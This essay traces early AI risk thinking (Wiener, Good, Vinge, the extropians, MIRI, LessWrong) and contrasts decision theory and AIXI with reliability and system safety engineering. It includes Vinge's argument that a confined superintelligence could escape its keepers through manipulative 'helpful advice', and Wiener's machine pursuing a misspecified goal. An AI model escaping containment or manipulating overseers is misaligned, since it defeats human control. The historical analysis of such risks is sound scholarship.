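# Why early AI risk thinking was framed through decision theory and agent design rather than reliability engineering

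## Decision theory, reliability engineering and system safety: the basic ideas

Early thinking about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerned machines that nobody had built. From roughly 1993 to 2016, a fairly small group of futurists, philosophers and self-taught theorists asked what would follow if someone created a superintelligence, a machine or mind far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. They tended to picture it as an idealized agent that has goals and beliefs and picks whichever action best serves its goals. Much of their vocabulary came from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. The dates are a convention, since people worried about thinking machines before 1993 and the habits of thought formed in those years continued after 2016.

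Engineers who keep aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices safe had decades of experience with dangerous machines, but they took little part in this discussion. Among them, reliability engineers try to keep parts and systems from failing. System safety engineers treat freedom from accidents as a property of the whole system, including its people and organizations, and some of them think that preventing failures is a poor guide to preventing accidents.

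### Agents and expected utility

Decision theorists use the word "agent" for anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. They describe an agent by its beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and its preferences, which rank one outcome above another or treat the two as equally good. A utility function turns that ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Most decision theorists today don't use "utility" to mean pleasure or money, since an agent may prefer giving money away to spending it on dinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that covers how preferences and beliefs should fit together and sets aside which desires are appropriate. A utility function can therefore represent even foolish or cruel goals, which mattered a good deal once people began to imagine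 machines with utility functions.

When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, the standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the action, U(o) is its utility, and Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes". Expected utility is thus the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

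The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without one has utility 10.

- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The walker should take the umbrella. If the three outcomes keep the same order but their numbers change to 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Choices under uncertainty therefore require numbers that reflect how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order.

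Decision theorists measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another by offering it gambles, which they call lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The theorist offers a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjusts the odds until the traveller no longer cares which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only the relative distances between outcomes matter.

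This procedure assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility in the first place. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that one can derive the assumption from conditions on preferences alone. There are four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
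- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B, as in the case of Bangkok.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The idea, as *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains it, is that an outcome which does not depend on the choice should not sway the choice.

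The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that any agent whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This result is conditional and easy to overstate. abramdemski's *VNM Theorem*, on LessWrong, an internet forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, sums it up by equating rational decision making with "best-average-case decision making". That follows only if one already accepts the four conditions as requirements of rationality. Philosophers dispute these conditions, often completeness in particular. It is far from obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

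The theorem also does not specify what happens inside the agent. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility and need not have the concept. The theory describes people rather poorly, since their choices depart from it in many situations. The theorem does not establish whether a very advanced machine would have to meet the four conditions.

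Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the phrase "given the action". In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right nine times in ten has put $1 million in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence about what she did. Counting dollars as utility, the expected value of taking one box is then 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both leaves you $1,000 richer either way. In ordinary cases, where the state of the world does not vary with what you choose, both groups give the same advice.

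### Reliability and the fault tree

Reliability engineering arose from a more practical difficulty. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces it to the armed forces' growing purchases of electronics after the Second World War and the high failure rate of space missions in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Nancy Leveson is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on system safety.

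Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what its specification requires for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers often express it as a mean time between failures. A component fails only when it does not meet its specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. To raise reliability, engineers add duplicate parts, keep spares on standby, make parts stronger than the expected load requires, run components below their rated load and replace them on a schedule.

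Engineers also use fault trees to calculate how likely a failure is. A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top, such as "no cooling water reaches the reactor". The analyst draws the possible causes of that event as branches, then the causes of each cause, until reaching events with known probabilities. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. Engineers first developed the method for complicated weapons programmes such as the Minuteman missile, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned it into a textbook technique. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets down material from a course that more than 200 of the commission's staff and contractors had taken since 1975.

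Take a tree with two branches. A pump supplies the cooling water, a backup pump stands ready, and each fails when needed with probability 0.001. The water stops only if both fail, so the branches meet in an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Two mediocre pumps seem to have produced an excellent system. But suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as a flood in the pump room or a mistake that the same crew makes on both machines. The shared cause then strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining, independent failures have probability 0.0009 for each pump, and coincide with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than one in a million. The sum is:

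0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand

The risk is a hundred times higher than first calculated, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it, so a third pump in the same room would barely reduce it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such common-cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", and competent analysts include the ones they know about in the tree.

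The problem is the common causes of failure that engineers don't know about, or would not think of as equipment failures. When the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India released methyl isocyanate in December 1984, killing at least 2,000 people, many of its safety devices were out of action at once, including the refrigeration unit, the flare tower, the vent scrubber and some of the instruments for monitoring the plant. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that a standard risk assessment would most likely have treated these as separate failures and found their coincidence too improbable to consider. In her view, they had common origins in engineering and management decisions. Fault trees seldom include such decisions, because nobody knows what probability to assign them.

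Engineers have not always trusted quantitative risk estimates. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave a probability of mission success so low that the agency largely gave up on quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In the meantime, it relied on qualitative methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part might fail and what would follow.

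### Reliable and unsafe

One of Leveson's cases shows how a calculation can be right about how likely parts are to fail and still miss the cause of an accident. An Air Force system had a relief valve that an operator could open to release excess pressure, and a second valve in case the first did not open. As in the two-pump problem, an extensive risk assessment correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. One day the operator gave the command to open the first valve. It stayed shut, but its indicator lights came on, so the operator did not open the second valve, and the system exploded. The designers had wired the lights to show that power had reached the valve, not that it had opened. The analysts had no probability for that mistake, and Leveson remarks that anyone who had spotted it would have fixed the wiring instead of estimating how likely it was.

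A part did fail in this accident, but her more radical point is that accidents can happen without any part failing. According to the accepted explanation, the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its legs sent spurious signals to the onboard computer as they unfolded during the descent. Such noise was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so they wrote a program that shut off the descent engines on receiving one. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

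A similar accident happened at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a signal arrived that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air. More dependable valves or a second computer running the same program would not have prevented the accident, but a rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve would have.

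Leveson calls these component interaction accidents, in contrast to component failure accidents, and concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For example, an old railway semaphore did not need a reliable cable to be safe, because its weighted arm dropped to "stop" if the cable broke. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

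System safety engineers organize their work around hazards. Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. An accident is any unplanned event that causes an unacceptable loss, such as a lost life or a lost mission. In air traffic control, the hazard is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation. Defining it as two aircraft being in the air would be useless, because a system that never allowed that would have no purpose. What counts as a hazard also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Leveson advises drawing it to include whatever the designers can control. For the designers of a chemical plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the wind and the neighbours are part of the surroundings.

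System safety developed separately from reliability engineering. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and mostly blamed the pilots. During the 1950s some aerospace engineers argued that safety had to be designed into an aircraft from the start, as strength and stability were, but they had little success. Ballistic missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be put down to pilot error. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during tests. At one silo the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface and had not considered that it would need to be lowered again in peacetime. The Air Force published its first system safety specification in 1962, and a standard for all military procurement followed in 1969.

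Reliability engineering and system safety were never completely separate. Fault trees began as a tool of the missile programmes' safety engineers, and the nuclear commission's course was called "System Safety and Reliability Analysis". Leveson objects when analysts use such tools to look only for broken parts. She told MIT News that engineers "assume and are taught that reliability and safety are the same thing". That may be less true than it was, since the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, now also distinguishes the two on its topic page about safety.

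Leveson's case rests largely on accidents she picked to illustrate it, and she is also promoting her own method. But she credits the older approach with real success in commercial aviation, where engineers trace hazards to components and give each component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's limit. She attributes that success to the industry's conservatism, since designs change slowly enough for engineers to apply what they learn from each accident to the next aircraft. When airlines brought in computerized controls and cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft went up and pilots began to make different kinds of errors. If she is right, methods that concentrate on failure work better for familiar machines than for new ones.

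### The safety control structure

If accidents can happen without failures, engineers need another way to explain them. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify the constraints the system must respect, such as "the engines stay on until the spacecraft reaches the ground", and an accident happens when one of these constraints is not enforced.

Her basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller (a person, a computer or a whole organization) acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a way of observing it, and a process model, which represents the process's current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's model consists of the current temperature, the target and a rule or two about heating. An air traffic controller needs a far larger one. Feedback keeps the model up to date. When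 the model no longer matches the process, the controller may do something dangerous, omit something necessary, act at the wrong moment, or stop too soon or too late.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing them was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to check, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers often did. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he assumed that someone had shut them. His process model was wrong, and nothing in the control loop could correct it. Water flooded the undivided car deck, the ship capsized and 193 people died. The crewman's failure to close the doors was a cause, but it does not explain why a ship could sail without its captain knowing whether they were open.

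Answering that requires looking at more than one control loop. The company that sets the schedules and buys the ships also controls the captain, and it answers to regulators, insurers and courts. Leveson arranges these loops in a hierarchy called a safety control structure, which runs from the physical process through operators and managers to the legislature. One column covers the system's development and another covers its operation. Each level constrains the one below through laws, standards, budgets and procedures, and receives test results, audits, incident reports and complaints from it.

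She draws such a structure for the public water supply in Ontario, where the hazard is people's exposure to *E. coli* and other contaminants. Local utilities add chlorine and measure how much remains in the water, which is quicker than testing samples in a laboratory but less accurate. The province sets up and funds regulators and is supposed to check whether they do their job. Each level needs a model of the level below it and gets its information late. New standards can take years, and the technology may have changed by then.

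A controller in this scheme closely resembles the agent of decision theory. Both have a goal, a model of the world and a set of possible actions, and an engineer could describe an AI system in either vocabulary. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) used Leveson's terms to do so, some years after the early period ended. But the expected-utility formula includes only an agent's probabilities and utilities, not whoever gave it those utilities or might want to change them. In a safety control structure, every controller below the top has another above it, which sets its constraints and is supposed to detect when they are not working.

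## The people and forums that first took up superintelligence

### A warning from control engineering

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a lecture in Chicago about machines that act faster than the people in charge of them can react. Wiener had helped design an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War, and according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, that work led him and several colleagues to develop a science of feedback systems, which he named cybernetics. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) argued that machines could go beyond the limitations of their designers, and that this made them both effective and dangerous.

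Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest version gives fixed weights to factors such as captured pieces and mobility, then plays the move with the highest total. A learning version also periodically reviews old games to work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. By then the designers no longer understood well how the machine reached its decisions.

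Wiener thought of human supervision as a feedback loop, much as Leveson later did. Being able to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't find out in time that they should. Wiener compared such people to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because the body sends no information about its position. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may be bankrupted by a large stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In Leveson's terms, the owner has a goal and can act on the process, but the owner's process model is six months out of date. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

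He applied this to nuclear war. A machine could not be trained to conduct one from experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Theorists now use the term "goal misspecification" for giving a machine an objective that differs from what its makers want.

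Wiener reached this conclusion without picturing the machine as an ideal agent, so the worry about wrong purposes did not have to come from decision theory. He doubted that the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved the expected-utility theorem, described real game-playing machines. It suited noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility. In chess or war, a player cannot work through the whole chain of best replies to best replies, and good players instead exploit the known habits of a particular opponent.

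No engineering programme followed, and one can only infer why. Wiener gave a warning but no method, and ended by urging scientists to use their imagination about where new techniques might lead. A checkers program was also harmless. The Air Force, by contrast, had missiles blowing up in their silos, and it published its first system safety specification two years after Wiener's warning.

Wiener had asked what happens when a machine's purpose is itself wrong. Control engineers went on to study safety, but they mostly worked on a different part of the problem. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes a line of research on robots and other automated systems that work alongside people. Its early practitioners drew on ergonomics and accident analysis, and the research inherited from aerospace a habit of verifying safety with mathematics and physical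 redundancy. For example, a self-driving car might change lanes according to an aggressive plan, with a safety rule ready to override the plan if other drivers behave unexpectedly. The car's engineers take its purpose as given (get into the next lane without hitting anyone) and check whether the controller achieves it.

AI researchers did not take up superintelligence either. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser finds it "rather alarming" that scientists who expected to build human-level AI between the 1950s and the 1970s showed so little interest in making it safe. Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, one of the organizations whose rise he describes, so his history is best read as a participant's account.

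*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) traces today's research on aligning AI with human intentions to the control theory of the mid-twentieth century. The problem does seem to have started there, but the people who later took it up seem less likely to have learned it from that field. On LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* remarks on "the strong overlap" between Wiener's lecture and the forum's own themes. There would have been little reason to point this out if the forum's regulars had learned the problem from Wiener.

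### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

The people who first took up superintelligence had learned the idea largely from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) described how this might happen quickly. Once people have built a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows, which might end in utopia or in extermination. Good thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

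The better-known version of the argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

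The argument does not establish how fast this would happen. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the explosion could be slow or could stop. Good did not intend the argument mainly as a warning. He began by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Most of his summary concerns a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, because he expected the first such machine to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry.

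Vernor Vinge, who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought Good's argument to a larger audience. He says in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that he first put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of human affairs stop working.

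Vinge considered two safeguards and rejected both. The first, favoured by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, was to confine the machine and inspect its output. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition between people would favour the unrestricted versions.

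Vinge's prisoner comparison assumes that a machine would want to get out, as human prisoners do, but he gave no reason why it would. Later theorists tried to supply one by asking what an agent needs to achieve almost any goal. Vinge's second argument concerns the companies and governments that choose which machine to build, so it does not depend on what the machine wants. An engineer would recognize it as a problem of organizations under pressure.

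Vinge also thought that superhuman intelligence might arise from computer networks together with their users, or from people working very closely with computers, without a separate machine mind. He called this intelligence amplification and considered it probably the easier route. Analyzing it would have required studying people and machines as one system, but the discussions that followed concentrated mostly on the machine alone.

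Engineers had opportunities to hear these ideas outside science fiction magazines. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes a note in which Good traces his paper to two talks, one at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at the winter meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. Vinge spoke at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Few people at these events are likely to have worked on safety, but lack of exposure alone cannot explain the engineers' absence.

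### Mailing lists and institutes

The people who did take up the subject met mainly online. A mailing list called extropians, started in 1991, brought together transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limitations. They discussed freezing the dead for later revival, nanotechnology, copying minds into computers, and AI. Robin Hanson joined at the start. He had degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, had worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA, and later became an economist at George Mason University. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish student of philosophy, mathematics, physics and AI, joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, contributed heavily as a teenager. He had no formal education after high school, and he said he was converted to the idea of the Singularity when he read page 47 of a book by Vinge.

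In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's 1993 paper, and 13 did. Yudkowsky thought one of them, Max More, underestimated how different an AI would be from a human. He began a long reply, which by 2000 had grown into his first extended account of "friendly" machine superintelligence. Friendly AI was his name for an advanced AI built so that its actions benefit humans.

In May 2000, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organization for AI safety. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that July. Around the same time he launched SL4, a mailing list for people already comfortable with such ideas. The institute's original mission was to build a safe advanced AI itself. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) reports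 that the institute later turned from hastening advanced AI to studying its dangers, though nobody is sure exactly when. It eventually changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

For years the institute did little more than support Yudkowsky's own research. In 2004 it hired an executive director, Tyler Emerson, who recruited Bostrom and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute as advisers. In February 2006 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who had also posted on the extropians list, gave it $100,000. Muehlhauser half-seriously says the institute in its modern form began with that donation. It held its first Singularity Summit the same year, and these annual conferences gave it access to technologists, investors and academics.

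Bostrom took a more academic route. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make transhumanism more respectable than it was on the Extropians mailing list, and in 2005 he became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In March 2012, by Muehlhauser's count, that institute and the Singularity Institute were the only major research institutes that concentrated on risks to humanity's survival.

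Because so few people were involved, their backgrounds mattered, and a safety engineer among the first dozen might have changed the vocabulary. Instead the group acquired a philosopher, an economist and a self-taught theorist, none of whom had a professional background in preventing accidents. Some people with engineering or scientific careers did address the subject. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, predicted in 1997 that machines would threaten human existence within a couple of decades. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies, a proposal that left little for a safety engineer to do.

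### One chance to reason correctly

Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* opened in November 2006, and Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for the next few years. He wrote about probability, common thinking errors, language, quantum mechanics, ethics, decision-making and AI. These posts, known as the Sequences, became the basis for LessWrong in 2009.

Muehlhauser reports why someone worried about superintelligence would spend three years teaching strangers to think better. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that humanity might not get a second chance. Researchers cannot set off a series of intelligence explosions and see which ones turn out well, so they have to predict, before building anything, what will make the outcome good. People are bad at that sort of prediction in well-documented ways, so a group that wants to succeed should first learn to correct its own errors.

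Each step is reasonable if one accepts the first. The conclusion is very different from the practice in commercial aviation, where engineers learn from each accident and change designs slowly. A theorist who doesn't expect accidents to provide useful lessons has to rely on argument.

Yudkowsky took his standard of correct reasoning from probability theory and decision theory. In 2003 he wrote a popular tutorial on Bayes' theorem, the rule for adjusting a probability when new evidence arrives. His readers learned to measure their own thinking against an ideal reasoner, and they used much the same ideal to picture the machine. I. J. Good had described a brain of artificial neurons and Wiener a checkers player, but LessWrong members pictured a superintelligence as something closer to a perfect version of the reasoners they were trying to become. No participant quite says that the first use of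 the ideal led to the second, but that inference would explain why decision theory seemed such a natural way to discuss the subject.

Concern about superintelligence came first, and the standard language of expected utility followed over the next few years. Burden and colleagues describe the 2000s as a shift from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning with the tools of decision theory, and treat Yudkowsky's work as part of that shift. But his *Creating Friendly AI* referred to "supergoals" and "subgoals" and never to utility functions, and Muehlhauser criticizes it for inventing terms that nobody else used.

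By 2005 the Singularity Institute was doing mathematical work. Over the next two years Yudkowsky worked at various times with Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc on how an AI could reason about its own decisions and on the logical limits on a system that tries to prove things about itself. They published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up the development of advanced AI before they knew how to make it safe.

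In 2009 Yudkowsky began to blog about problems in decision theory that arose from the project of building a Friendly AI. Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice has been predicted by someone who is right, say, nine times in ten, illustrates the connection. For humans such a predictor is a thought experiment, but a computer program can actually face one, because someone else may be able to read its code or run a copy of it before it chooses. A designer who wants to know what such a program will or should do therefore needs to settle the dispute between evidential and causal decision theorists, or find a theory that improves on both.

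The posts led to a workshop and then to a decision theory mailing list. Yudkowsky set out some of his results in *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2010, and other members posted theirs on LessWrong. In his history, Muehlhauser at first described the list as home to some of the most "advanced" decision theory in the world. A reader objected that this was false in many senses, and the word is now "interesting".

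Little of this appeared in academic journals. As of March 2012, the institute had more peer-reviewed publications due out that year than it had published from 2001 through 2011. A professional engineer who relied on journals and conferences could easily have missed the entire discussion.

Some engineers and programmers certainly read the forum, but its reader surveys could not establish what share of the readership came from any profession, because the people most attached to a community are the most likely to answer. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA*, a later analysis of LessWrong and the overlapping effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, treats such surveys as lower bounds on membership and cites an estimated response rate of 40% at effective altruist organizations. Data on respondents' occupations also would not show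 who chose the forum's concepts, since the writer of a post has more influence on its vocabulary than its readers do.

### The rational agent in academic AI

The forum's picture of AI was less eccentric than its surroundings. Burden and colleagues point out that AI researchers generally were moving towards models of rational agents that maximize expected value. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organized *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook, around the idea of the rational agent.

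They define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent does whatever it expects will maximize its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. The simplest agents react to what they perceive by fixed rules. More capable ones keep track of parts of the world they cannot see, pursue goals, or use a utility function to choose between conflicting goals. Wiener's question applies to the performance measure, which the designer supplies.

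The textbook also warned that perfect rationality is unattainable in complicated environments because it requires too much computation. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that has unlimited computation and starts with no knowledge of its surroundings.

AIXI takes turns with its environment. It performs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It assumes that some computer program generates what it receives, and considers every possible program. It throws out those that do not fit everything seen so far, and gives each of the rest a weight that depends on its length in bits:

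w(q) = 2^(−length of q)

A shorter program, and thus a simpler explanation, gets more weight. AIXI then scores each policy π, meaning a complete rule for what to do next in every situation, by the total reward R that each program would give for it over the agent's planned lifetime:

V(π) = Σ w(q) × R(q, π)

It follows the policy with the highest score and recalculates after each new observation. Apart from the scale of the weights, this is the expected-utility formula with programs replacing uncertain states of the world and reward replacing utility.

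Suppose only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI in effect gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Turning left earns a reward of 10 if the first program is correct and 0 if the second is. Turning right earns 4 if the first is correct and 40 if the second is.

- Left: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Right: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2

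AIXI turns right, betting on the less likely explanation because it pays so much better.

No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever produce an output. The model is useful because it replaces vague phrases such as "perfectly intelligent" with a definition that people can prove theorems about. The Singularity Institute's researchers studied AIXI-like designs between 2005 and 2007, and one of its later working papers examined when the expected utility of such an agent adds up to a definite number.

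AIXI also leaves out the agent's physical and institutional setting. The agent exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment but is not part of it, so it has no body to damage and no power supply. The equations treat the reward as an input, without explaining how it is produced. They include an operator or company only if one of the environment programs they sum over happens to contain one.

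Even on LessWrong, some people thought such models had misled the theorists. One commenter, who recommended ten years of software development as a cure for overconfidence, argued that practical programs do not score every possible action and pick the best. They work backwards from a goal, as someone who needs a neighbour to feed the pets might realize that the neighbour will need a spare key, and then look for a shop that cuts keys. Another member replied that working backwards is an efficient way for a utility maximizer to search. They disagreed about whether "maximizer" described how the machine would work or only what it would achieve. Decision theorists leave the same question open when they say that agents act "as if" they maximize expected utility.

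### Insiders' and outsiders' accounts

Participants tend to say the membership was narrow because other people weren't interested. Muehlhauser says that philosophers and AI researchers who worked on machine ethics focused on less powerful machines, and the question of human survival "was left to the futurists" from the mailing lists. Independent evidence supports this. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off the community as "very fringe". Even Martin Rees, an astrophysicist who wrote a book about threats to humanity, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at the edge of the visionary fringe or beyond it, and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

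Sociologists and other outside observers pay more attention to how the community stayed together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe it as an "epistemic community" with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They examine its web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, each of which recruits people and reinforces the ideas that attracted them. On this account, newcomers absorb moral convictions and technical concepts together, and may find it hard to question one without the other.

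*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to raise concerns about reliance on trust and reputation and the risk of an intellectual monoculture. Scholars of religion have also studied LessWrong. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Singler, who reads the forum's thought experiments as stories about the end of the world and as implicitly religious.

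Both accounts come from people with a position to defend. Muehlhauser ran one of the two institutes. Ahmed and colleagues published their article in a special issue whose editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say. Much of the article's evidence also comes from after 2016, including the money that cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation promised in 2022. That evidence cannot establish how a small online group came to describe AI in terms of utility functions during the 2000s.

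The best available numbers call for the same caution. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. This is strong evidence that those two groups were separate in those years. But the study did not treat reliability or system safety engineers as a group, so its figure does not directly measure how separate they were from early AI risk thinkers.

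The two accounts fit together fairly well if they apply to different times. Indifference outside the community explains why futurists had the subject to themselves in the 1990s. Once they had forums, donors and a shared vocabulary, outsiders had to learn that vocabulary to be heard, and members had less reason to look for another. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) lists safety engineering among the traditions to which AI safety can be traced, and reports that the field has more recently widened to include system safety. That is fair as a description of related ideas, but safety engineering was not part of the line of influence from Good and Vinge through the mailing lists to the institutes.

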